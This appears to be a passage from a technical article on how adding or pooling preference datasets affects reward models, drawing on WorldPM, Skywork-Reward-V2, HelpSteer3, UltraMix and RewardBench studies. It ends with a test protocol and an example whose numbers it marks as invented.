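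They tested the results on 18 sets of comparisons and adjusted the scores for response length and formatting. The table gives the average gain from starting with the forum data, along with three individual tests for the 72B model.

| Fine-tuning data | Average gain, 7B | Average gain, 72B | Mathematics | OffsetBias | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | +2.6 | +3.3 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 83.1 → 89.8 | 64.8 → 66.7 |
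| UltraFeedback | +1.2 | +1.4 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 65.1 → 66.9 |
| RLHFlow pool | +1.3 | +0.3 | 79.4 → 83.0 | 87.9 → 87.5 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

The gain was largest for the smallest dataset, mostly in mathematics, code and detecting polished but flawed answers. Safety results were mixed for the 72B model. With the RLHFlow pool, the average gain at 72B was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

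If the team had mixed HelpSteer2 into the forum data instead, a batch of 10,000 pairs would have contained about five from HelpSteer2. Used as the final stage, those 7,000 pairs had a large effect, not all of it good. The forum-trained models scored about 90% on a test of subtle factual errors before fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, and both the 7B and 72B models scored 82% afterward. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple features are easy to disrupt and that the final scores drift toward what the fine-tuning data alone would produce. The last dataset can therefore erase some of what the model learned from the large one, so builders who use this order need to check for losses in skills that the small dataset doesn't cover.

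During the first stage, more forum data reduced error on tests with planted mistakes and, at least for the largest model, on tests with verifiable answers. Error on subjective judgments, such as Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's ratings and GPT-4's preferences, soon levelled off or rose at every model size. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style, since the models came to favour long answers less while some of the judges still liked them. Adjusting for length and formatting made the 72B model better than the 7B one on most of these tests, but extra data still didn't help. Even so, predictions of Chatbot Arena votes improved by 0.6 to 1.9 points after fine-tuning. The forum data seems to have taught the models something useful for a later stage, even when it didn't directly improve their predictions of these judgments.

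The benefit carried over to policy training. The team fine-tuned two 72B reward models on in-house preferences, one with the forum stage and one without, and trained a 32B language model against each. The policy trained against the reward model with the forum stage scored higher on all eight benchmarks, including 64.5 versus 56.6 on in-house coding tasks and 93.1 versus 91.1 on Arena Hard.

The experiments show that using the forum data first works better than removing it. They include no model trained on a mix of the forum data and a small dataset, so they don't show whether using the forum data first also works better than mixing, which is the comparison relevant to dilution.

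These results suggest that if SHP, which also relies on forum votes, lowers accuracy in a mixture, a builder could try it as a first training stage before giving up on it. However, SHP comes from Reddit, which was a much weaker source than StackExchange when Wang and colleagues trained a 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each site. The Reddit model scored 77.0 on RewardBench and 55.1 on Chatbot Arena votes, while the StackExchange model scored 84.4 and 62.8. Quora scored only 69.0 on RewardBench, but rose to 85.4 after the team removed the pairs on which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. The same filter raised StackExchange by only half a point. Filtering might improve Reddit data too, though the team argues that it mostly teaches the new model the existing model's preferences.

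The size of the first stage is also a problem, because the smallest amount of forum data the team tried before fine-tuning was 5 million pairs, while the version of SHP in the RLHFlow pool has 93,301.

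## When has adding more preference data helped?

Skywork AI trained its first reward models, which reached the top of RewardBench, on 80,000 preference pairs and its next generation on 26 million. With the same 8-billion-parameter base model, the average score over seven benchmarks rose from 69.1 to 85.8. This is the strongest published evidence against the idea that smaller preference datasets are better. But the gain depended on checking the labels. In an earlier test, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the team's reward model.

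### How Skywork built its pool

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. More than 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. The team could not check that many pairs by hand, so it used a small number of human judgments to guide language models and reward models that checked the rest.

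The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. Language models wrote notes on each pair, including the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, and what a good response should contain. Human annotators then judged some of the pairs with access to these notes. They could use search engines and AI assistants, but had to make the final decision themselves. The team dropped pairs when annotators could not tell which response was better, and the remaining human-judged pairs became the gold set.

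Each round had three steps.

1. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and kept the saved version that did best on the gold set.
2. It found the gold pairs that this model got wrong or was unsure about, and fetched similar unchecked pairs from the public data. Each mistake brought in eight new pairs. A correct answer brought in four if the model gave it a probability of 0.55, and one if the probability was 0.9.
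3. Several language models labelled the new pairs. Their instructions included similar pairs from the gold set with the human verdicts. Each model answered several times, and the team combined the answers within each model and then across models.

The second stage covered the remaining 39 million pairs without new human work. The best reward model from the first stage scored each pair, and if it disagreed with the original label, language models judged the pair, again guided by gold examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, also had to agree with the original label. About 26 million pairs were kept and 14 million were discarded.

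Fewer than 20 people together annotated 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which implies roughly 100,000 human labels, or one for every 400 pairs in the collection.

### The results on seven benchmarks

Besides RewardBench, the seven benchmarks include its harder successor, RewardBench 2, and two tests from the PPE project. One PPE test is based on Chatbot Arena votes, and the other on answers that can be marked right or wrong. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness in 49 kinds of task. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a copy that contains a small planted error, and sometimes gives the wrong answer the better style. JudgeBench uses difficult questions in which one answer is correct.

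| Training data | Base model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80K set | Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| 80K set | Gemma 2 27B | 94.3 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| 26 million | Qwen3 0.6B | 85.2 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| 26 million | Llama 3.2 3B | 93.0 | 81.1 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| 26 million | Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| 26 million plus flipped pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |

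The 80K rows use the version of the set without the prompts that overlapped with RewardBench. Most of the improvement doesn't show up on RewardBench, where the 8B model gained 3.3 points, compared with 28.1 on RM-Bench. Even the 0.6B model, which did much worse than the older 8B model on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, beat it on the other five benchmarks.

Comparing the two 8B Llama models comes close to showing the effect of the data, since both used the Bradley-Terry loss, but their batch size, learning rate and number of passes also differed. The base model mattered too. Qwen3 8B averaged only 79.3 after training on the same 26 million pairs.

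The labellers had also improved. In the last rounds the team used language models from 2025, some with web search, and these labellers working together averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks. ArmoRM, which labelled most of the 80K set, averaged 67.4. The new reward models therefore benefited from stronger labellers as well as more pairs.

The improvement carried over to policies. The team trained two small language models by reinforcement learning with different reward models and averaged the results over four chat benchmarks.

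| Reward model | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 80K set, 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 80K set, 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| 26 million, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| 26 million, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The older 8B reward model made the Llama policy worse, while the new one raised its score by 7.7 points. The team drew the training prompts from its own preference pool. This probably favoured the new reward models, which had trained on far more of that pool than the old ones.

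### Raw, checked and flipped pairs

To separate the effects of data quality and quantity, Liu and colleagues trained new reward models after each round of the first stage on three versions of the data collected so far: all pairs with their original labels, only the pairs that passed the checks, and the passing pairs plus the failed pairs with their labels reversed. They also repeated the process without human labels, using only the reward model and the language model judges.

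| Data up to | Raw | Checked | Checked plus flipped | Checked without people | Checked without people, plus flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

These results come from an early version of the collection, with 16 million pairs. Each round's data includes everything from the rounds before, so each column shows the effect of adding data. Raw data raised the score by 2.2 points over eight rounds. When the team then added about 12 million more raw pairs from the second stage, the reward model did not beat the one trained on the starting set, so even that small gain seems to have disappeared. The checked data raised the score by 8 points in the first stage, and its largest improvement came in the second.

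Random label noise is a poor explanation for the failure of the raw data. Even if all 14 million discarded pairs in the full collection had reversed labels, the flip rate would be 35%, and each raw pair would be worth 0.09 clean ones in the majority-vote model. The 13 million raw pairs would then be worth more than a million clean pairs, which is more than the whole first stage contained. Yet training on them gave a score about 8 points lower than training on the first stage's checked pairs. The wrong labels probably lean in consistent directions or reflect standards that the benchmarks don't share.

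The flipped pairs support the idea that many public labels are backwards. Adding them raised the score by 4 points at round 8 and by 2.8 points for the final 8B model. People agreed with 92% of the new labels in a sample of flipped pairs, and with 86% of the labels that the checks had left unchanged. But flipping needs a reliable judge. Without human labels, flipping lowered the score in most rounds, and when the team used its two older reward models to choose the pairs, people agreed with only 60% of the flips. Liu and colleagues say they did not examine the flipped pool thoroughly and that some discarded pairs were neither wrong nor useless.

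Adding more pairs still helped, but by less as the collection grew. In one run on the 16 million pairs, the 8B model surpassed the best open 70B reward model after training on only 290,000 of them (1.8%). A typical reward model builder could therefore get much of the benefit from a few hundred thousand well-checked pairs.

### How much the human labels contributed

The team also measured the effects of the steps separately in the first round, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9.

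However, the gain from human labels varied with the labelling procedure. In a separate test, annotators relabelled three groups of pairs, using a different procedure for each. The reward model improved by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had the notes on each pair, and by 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and AI assistants. Reward models trained on the three groups had differed by up to 0.6 points before relabelling, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance. Crowdworkers labelled many older datasets, including HH-RLHF, much as the annotators labelled the first group.

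Agreement with the gold labels followed a similar pattern. People working without AI tools matched the gold label on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones. Language models alone matched 75% and 63%, but when shown similar human-labelled examples, they matched 93% and 84%.

### Thirty-nine public datasets and one big pool

Most builders can't run a nine-month annotation project, so the effect of pooling public datasets as they are matters more to them. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets and one more on all 39 combined.

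The pooled model averaged 68.9 over the seven benchmarks. A model trained on the best single dataset, which the Allen Institute for AI had assembled for its 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, averaged 69.4. Models trained on the institute's three mixtures for Tulu 3, the successor to Tulu 2.5, scored between 68.1 and 68.7. Liu and colleagues take the half-point gap as a sign that accumulating preference pairs does not work. The gap is too small to show that pooling did harm, but pooling clearly brought no gain over the best existing mixtures.

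Pooling the datasets did save the builder from having to know which one was best. The median dataset averaged 65.7, and only two of the 39 beat the pool, so a builder who picked one at random would usually have done worse.

The result also depends heavily on the benchmark. The pool scored 79.5 on RewardBench, where 25 of the 39 single datasets beat it, and 73.7 on RMB, where only one did. The data released by the Tulu 2.5 team, which includes UltraFeedback, follows the same pattern. It scored 76.7 on RewardBench, against 85.0 for a version of UltraFeedback alone, but it was 2.2 points ahead on RMB.

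### HelpSteer3, in parts and in a pool

HelpSteer3 is NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2 and has more than four times as many pairs. Wang and colleagues collected four subsets of conversations: general, science, programming and multilingual. For the last three, they hired annotators with relevant degrees, software jobs or language skills. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on different combinations of the subsets, both as a standard reward model and as a generative one, which writes a critique before it gives a score.

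| Subsets | Pairs collected | Standard: RM-Bench | Standard: JudgeBench | Generative: RM-Bench | Generative: JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1 | 69.7 | not reported | not reported |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| All four | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 | 82.7 | 75.1 |

The generative models started from a different, 49-billion-parameter reasoning model, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

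Adding science and code to the general subset improved the standard reward model's scores on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Adding the multilingual subset to those three then lowered the scores by 1.4 and 4.8 points, respectively. This negative transfer occurred even though the human data was carefully collected and the annotators agreed closely (weighted kappa of 0.857).

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to style. The reward model trained on the English subsets relied heavily on length. It picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Different companies supplied the annotators for the English and multilingual subsets, and the prompts came from different places, so the two groups of annotators may have learned to weigh style differently.

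Mixing the data worked better for the generative reward model. Training it on all four subsets gave its best JudgeBench score, although training on the multilingual subset alone gave a better RM-Bench score. Writing a critique first may help a model identify which standard applies to a question. But it makes scoring take more than 100 times as much compute, according to Wang and colleagues, which is a serious drawback for training a policy.

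The English reward model produced the best policy. Training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with it raised the Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0. The policy trained with the best reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference scored 80.7, and the one trained with the multilingual reward model scored only 69.8, despite that reward model's high score on RM-Bench. The additional English data therefore seems to have helped in policy training, though the base models and training prompts also differed.

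Liu and colleagues' test of the 39 datasets also compared a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 alone with one trained on all the datasets pooled together. Their average scores were similar, at 68.2 for HelpSteer3 alone and 68.9 for the pool. But pooling lowered the RewardBench score from 87.2 to 79.5 and raised the RMB score from 66.6 to 73.7, so HelpSteer3 alone is the better choice for a builder who cares about RewardBench, and the pool is better for RMB. Smaller pools, such as Nemotron-Cascade's 82,000 pairs, may give different results.

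### Putting discarded pairs back

A strict filter can throw away useful data, as Liu and colleagues found in the first Skywork project. After cutting their 80,000 pairs to 66,000, they selected 20,000 of the Magpie pairs they had rejected earlier and trained again.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 66,000 refined pairs | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| The same plus 20,000 recovered pairs | 95.5 | 96.8 |

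In this additive comparison, adding data helped on both base models, but only by about half a point, and later results justify the team's doubt about overfitting. Removing the overlapping prompts from the 80K set raised the 8B model's RewardBench score by 0.6 points, about as much as adding the 20,000 recovered pairs did. But when the Skywork-Reward-V2 project tested the models from before and after the removal on all seven benchmarks, the 8B model's average fell from 70.1 to 69.1, mostly because of a 7-point drop on RM-Bench, while the 27B model's average rose by 0.7.

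*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar recovery with DPO. The researchers started with five public sources: TuluDPO (the preference data from Tulu 3), a general mixture called ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, and a set of programming pairs. A language model rated the quality and difficulty of each prompt, and a reward model from the RLHFlow project scored both responses. In the four general sources, the reward model agreed with the label on only 70% to 80% of the pairs.

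The team kept pairs that had a good prompt and a chosen response scoring higher than the rejected one. It then removed duplicate prompts and the pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses, which left 170,000 pairs. Policies trained on them were weak at code and at following precise instructions, so the team added 17,000 pairs, mainly on mathematics and code. It then added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with slightly worse prompts but high reward scores. The final set is called UltraMix.

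The table averages the scores over the eight language models the team trained, each tested on 14 benchmarks.

| Training data | Pairs | Share from TuluDPO | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | | | 44.3 |
| TuluDPO | about 270,000 | 100% | 47.4 |
| First filtered set | 170,000 | 68% | 47.6 |
| With mathematics and code added | 187,000 | 76% | 48.6 |
| With instruction following added (UltraMix) | 190,000 | 81% | 49.0 |

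UltraMix beat TuluDPO with 30% fewer pairs, but most of the gain came from adding pairs back after filtering. The filtered set of 170,000 pairs was barely better than TuluDPO on average, and worse on two of the eight models. The team then added pairs back in two steps, and all eight models improved at each step.

The whole set grew by only 20,000 pairs between the first version and the last. Going by the published shares, it gained about 38,000 TuluDPO pairs and lost about 17,000 UltraFeedback pairs. TuluDPO already contains much of UltraFeedback, so when the team removed duplicates again, it probably replaced UltraFeedback's copies with TuluDPO's. Part of the improvement may therefore come from this replacement.

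Djuhera and colleagues also decided what to add after seeing the benchmark results, then measured the improvement on the same benchmarks, which probably makes the final set look slightly better than it is. Most of UltraMix comes from one source, so it is better evidence for cleaning a good dataset and filling its gaps than for pooling five datasets.

### What the successful additions share

The additions that helped mostly filled a known gap. Skywork fetched pairs that resembled its reward model's mistakes. Djuhera and colleagues added the kinds of tasks their policies were weak on. The last 3,000 pairs, under 2% of the set, brought almost a quarter of the improvement over TuluDPO. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons also filled a known gap. The size of an addition seems to matter less than whether the existing data already covers it.

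The Skywork and UltraMix projects also judged every source by the same standard. Skywork used its human-checked gold set, and Djuhera and colleagues used a reward model for UltraMix. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3 suggests why a common standard matters. Its annotators agreed with each other, but that doesn't show that their labels agree with the rest of the pool.

The main exception is the unfiltered forum votes in *WorldPM*, but they helped as a separate first stage of training, before a smaller dataset determined how the final model judged responses.

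Using a common judge also limits what a reward model can learn from the pool. Skywork's annotators worked first on objective and uncontroversial pairs and dropped those they could not decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences, and that a single reward model may not capture conflicting preferences. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for adding data on questions with a clearly better answer than on questions of taste, where people would disagree about which labels to flip.

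## How can a team test whether a new source hurts?

A team can test a new source by training reward models with and without it, repeating each run, and comparing the results on a test that resembles what the finished model will be used for. RewardBench alone is a poor test because, among its top models, a higher score has not reliably meant a better policy. To find out why a source hurts, the team can do a few more training runs, each changing one thing about how it uses the source.

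### Does a higher RewardBench score mean a better policy?

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their average scores on newer benchmarks. Models that scored higher on RewardBench generally scored higher on the newer benchmarks too. But as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, the average on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

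Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, directly tested the link between reward models and the policies trained with them. They trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different popular reward model. The original Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, mostly from Chatbot Arena, and each reward model scored all 16. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and a random response from the reward model's ranking became the rejected one. The team ran DPO on these pairs and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes in six days.

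The Arena Score in the table is a rating calculated from those votes with the Bradley-Terry model. Its 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. The RewardBench scores come from the first Skywork paper, by Liu and colleagues, which did not include Nexusflow's Athene models or the smaller InternLM2 model.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Agreement with Arena votes | Arena Score of its policy |
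|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | | 62.1% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 89.4 | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.8 | 60.6% | 1189 |
| Starting model, no DPO | | | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 92.5 | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 93.8 | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 92.2 | 59.3% | 1172 |

Visitors liked the policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model on RewardBench no better than the starting model. Across the six reward models with both scores, the correlation works out to about −0.7, and Frick and colleagues also report a negative correlation for top models. Six models are too few to show that optimizing for RewardBench does harm, but using it to choose among these six would have led to a poor choice.

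Frick and colleagues then looked for a better predictor of the Arena Scores. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. Simple accuracy on the votes predicted best, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena Scores. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team gave most weight to a reward model's weakest categories instead of using its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak spot during training. Measures of how well a reward model ranks whole language models had a correlation near zero.

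These coefficients are uncertain. With nine policies, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared many measures before choosing the best. Much of the pattern also comes from the two Athene reward models, which Frick and Li had worked on. The correlation between the last two columns of the table is 0.71 with all nine reward models and 0.28 without those two. Three of the nine agreed with the votes less often than a baseline that favours the longer answer (59.8%), but one of them, OffsetBias, still trained a better policy than most. Frick and colleagues add that their results apply to one 8B model and to DPO, and may not hold for PPO.

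### What did RewardBench 2 change?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench from the same group. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots. The group checked the prompts against twenty common evaluations and found no overlap.

Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25% instead of the 50% it would get with two responses. A reward model that independently beat each wrong response 80% of the time would get about 51% of these prompts right. Leading models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on RewardBench.

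The six categories are factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (answering the question the user asked) and ties. A ties question has several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model earns credit for scoring every right answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gap between right and wrong wider than the spread among the right answers. This category can therefore show changes in the size of score gaps, such as those from random label flips, that ordinary accuracy misses.

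Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on the new benchmark with their best-of-16 sampling results on seven evaluations, and found a correlation of 0.87. The models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so this is weaker evidence that the benchmark can distinguish between two good reward models.

With PPO, the link between RewardBench 2 score and policy quality was much weaker. The experiments used 17 reward models to train policies, starting from an 8B model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. RewardBench 2 identified the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. The Tulu 2.5 experiments showed a similar mismatch between reward model accuracy and policy score.

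Two kinds of mismatch significantly lowered the policy scores. The policy in these runs came from Tulu 3, and reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct produced worse policies than those built on Tulu 3, even though they scored higher on the benchmark. Reward models trained only on Skywork's pairs also did worse when PPO used the Tulu 3 prompts. A team testing a source should therefore build every reward model on the same base, preferably one related to the policy, and keep the PPO prompts fixed.

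Malik and colleagues also suggest why RewardBench stopped being informative. They had trained their 17 reward models without tuning them to either benchmark, and the models' scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was weaker among other groups' models, and Malik and colleagues suspect those groups had optimised for the older benchmark. A team that keeps using one test to choose sources will make it uninformative in the same way, so it needs a second test that it uses only once.

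### Test prompts in the training data

A source may also contain the benchmark's own prompts. The RewardBench maintainers have a script that flags training prompts that share at least seven consecutive words with a test prompt, and Liu and colleagues ran it on several preference sets.

| Dataset | Flagged prompts in the dataset | RewardBench prompts they match |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow pool, 700K version | 15,349 | 800 |
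| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, first release | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, after removal | 445 | 460 |

Most of Skywork's flagged prompts came from the part of Magpie that Llama 3.1 405B wrote. The maintainers suspect that the model had seen the test prompts in training and reproduced them when asked to invent user questions. A team can therefore add test prompts to its training data without copying any benchmark.

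Removing this overlap unexpectedly raised the score of Skywork's 8B model from 92.5 to 93.1. The gain was largest in Safety (2.1 points), while Chat fell by 1.1. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference. NVIDIA's score, by contrast, had fallen slightly after a similar removal.

Training on a prompt that also appears in the benchmark can raise or lower the benchmark score, because the prompt doesn't reveal the benchmark's answers and its preference label may agree with the benchmark's standard or contradict it. It makes sense to remove flagged prompts from both the base set and the source before the first run, since a change in score after adding a source could otherwise come from the overlap.

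### How large must a difference be before it counts?

A reward model can get different scores on the same test. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, one model scored 76.4%, 77.1% and 77.6% on the same 985 prompts when the software processed them 1, 5 and 20 at a time. The first and last scores differ by 11 prompts because of rounding and the way the software pads texts to equal length. The newsletter estimates the unavoidable error at 1% to 3% for most results of this kind. Scoring every model with the same settings removes part of this error.

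Results also vary between training runs, because each run starts with a random final layer and sees the pairs in a random order. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on three similar subsets of data for Skywork-Reward-V2 and found that their scores differed by up to 0.6 points. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.35, though three runs give only a rough estimate and some of the spread comes from the different pairs. They also thought that a gain of 0.1 points might be chance. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, but their main comparison of training data lists only the best run for each combination, so it doesn't show how much runs vary.

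If s is the standard deviation between runs and the team trains k models on each training set, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

s · √(2/k)

The table shows how big the difference must be to be significant at the usual 5% level. A single category varies more than an average over several, so the last column uses a larger s.

| Runs per training set | Smallest convincing difference, s = 0.35 | Smallest convincing difference, s = 1.0 |
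|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |

With one run per training set, a team can't estimate s. If s is 0.35, two runs on the same data would differ by more than a point about one time in twenty. Skywork's gains from filtering its first pool (0.7 and 1.2 points) are about that size.

Repeated training doesn't show whether the result would hold on different test questions. For that, the team counts the items that only one of the two models gets right. If the first model alone is right on b items and the second alone on c, the difference is convincing when

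(b − c) / √(b + c)

is above about 2. Suppose two models disagree on 60 of the 456 Chat Hard items, with a split of 38 to 22. The result is 16 / 7.7, or 2.07, so a gap of 3.5 points only just counts.

A comparison by Malik and colleagues shows why category scores need this caution. They trained reward models on the Tulu 3 preference data (270,000 pairs), with and without Skywork's 80,000 pairs. With Skywork added, the average on RewardBench 2 rose for every base model they tried this on, for example from 63.5 to 68.2 with the Tulu 3 8B model. With that model, however, the mathematics score fell from 62.3 to 57.9. This could be negative transfer on one target, but it could easily be luck, because the fall amounts to 8 of 183 items, each figure is the best of several runs, and the same addition raised mathematics by 7 points with Qwen 2.5 7B.

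### Six training sets that separate the causes

The following protocol combines designs that researchers have used separately. The combination is a proposal, and its predictions come from the arithmetic of flipped labels, conflicting standards and dilution, with no experiment behind the whole. The team names its target first, then trains on six sets:

1. The base set alone.
2. The base set plus the source as it comes.
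3. The base set plus the same source pairs, with labels from a trusted judge who follows the target's standard.
4. The base set plus a random sample of the source, capped at a fifth of the pool.
5. The whole source first, then the base set, as in the *WorldPM* experiments.
6. The base set plus as many extra pairs as the source supplied, but of the same kind as the base.

The judge for the third set should reverse wrong labels rather than remove the pairs. Removing them would also shrink the source's share of the data, and the team couldn't tell whether the better labels or the smaller share had helped. The judge also has to be accurate, since checking labels with language models alone barely improved Skywork-Reward-V2. A weak judge would make the source's labels seem harmless, so the team should first test the judge on pairs that people have labelled carefully.

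The sixth set, which adds more pairs of the base's own kind, is a control for size and training time. All six sets should get the same number of passes through the data, so larger sets get more training steps. If the sixth set also lowers the score, the training settings are at fault and the other comparisons mean little.

Few teams have enough spare trusted pairs for the control, since they would already be training on them, but they can run the whole test at a smaller scale. With 20,000 trusted pairs and a source of 60,000, a team could take 5,000 trusted pairs as the base, sample 15,000 from the source, and use the other 15,000 trusted pairs for the control. This keeps the one-to-three ratio of trusted to new pairs, but the result could change at full size.

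### What does each explanation predict?

The table assumes that the source lowers the score and that one cause is responsible.

| Training set | Wrong labels | Different standard | Dilution | Which explanations predict the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base plus source | below base | below base | below base | all three |
| Base plus relabelled source | at or above base | at or above base | still below base | wrong labels and different standard |
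| Base plus capped source | some of the loss may remain | loss mostly gone | loss mostly gone | different standard and dilution |
| Source first, then base | near base or above | near base or above | near base or above | all three |
| Base plus similar pairs | at or above base | at or above base | at or above base | all three |

Relabelling is the best way to tell the causes apart. If new labels don't help, the old labels weren't the problem, and dilution becomes the most likely of the three explanations.

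If relabelling does help, the original labels were either mistaken or correct by a different standard, and more training won't show which. To find out, reviewers can judge a few hundred source pairs twice, once by the rules the source's labellers followed and once by the target's rules. Labels that are wrong under both sets of rules are errors, and labels that are wrong only under the target's rules reflect a different standard.

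The capped run is weaker evidence. If the source follows a different standard, the base's preferred order returns once the base's share of the pool is large enough, but random errors have no such threshold. In the majority-vote model, if the source has 40% flipped labels and supplies ten pairs for every clean base pair, capping it at a fifth of the pool raises the pool's value only from 0.82 to 0.88 times that of the base alone, so two thirds of the loss remains. Errors that lean one way act more like a different standard, so capping helps more with them.

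Training on the source first helps regardless of why the source hurts, so it can't identify the cause. It shows whether the source is worth keeping without relabelling. The team should check the results for each category, because the second stage of training can erase skills that only the source taught.

A source can also have correct labels but prompts or responses unlike the target's. Such a source will usually look like dilution in all six runs, and the remedies are the same. If accuracy in a category falls towards 50%, this suggests the signal has weakened, while accuracy well below 50% means the reward model has learned the opposite preference, as happened with helpfulness and harmlessness in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

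### From reward scores to a policy

Five runs on each of the six sets means 30 reward models. The best-of-N test takes little compute because all of them can score the same collection of responses. Training policies takes more, so a team might do it only for the base, the base plus source, and the best of the remedies. Frick and colleagues' design uses fairly little compute for this, since it needs one batch of responses from the starting model and a DPO run for each reward model. If the team plans to use PPO in production, it should repeat at least the final comparison with PPO.

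Comparing policies by votes also takes large samples. The best policy in Frick and colleagues' experiment finished 38 points above the starting model, which on the usual Arena scale means winning about 55% of votes against it. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split takes about 2,400 votes. With only 100 prompts, a win rate must differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points to be detectable.

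### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A company has 20,000 trusted pairs for its assistant and considers adding 60,000 pairs labelled by votes on a programming forum. It tests at quarter scale, with 5,000 trusted pairs and 15,000 from the forum, and trains five reward models on each set. The standard deviation between runs is 0.5 points for the average and about 1.0 for a category, so the company counts only differences of at least 0.7 points in the average or 1.5 points in a category.

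| Training set | Pairs | Chat | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5,000 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Base plus source | 20,000 | 75.0 | 64.0 | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| Base plus relabelled source | 20,000 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 76.0 |
| Base plus capped source | 6,250 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 74.5 |
| Source first, then base | 15,000, then 5,000 | 75.0 | 70.5 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
| Base plus similar pairs | 20,000 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |

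The control gained 3 points, so the larger training set did no harm in itself. The forum pairs lowered the score by 2 points on average, and the only category with a convincing loss was code, which fell 6 points. Relabelling removed that loss, which rules out dilution as the main cause.

Reviewers then judged 500 of the forum's code pairs twice. They agreed with the votes 79% of the time when asked which answer forum readers would find more useful, but only 57% of the time when asked which code was correct. The votes were mostly accurate about what forum readers find useful, but the company was using a different standard.

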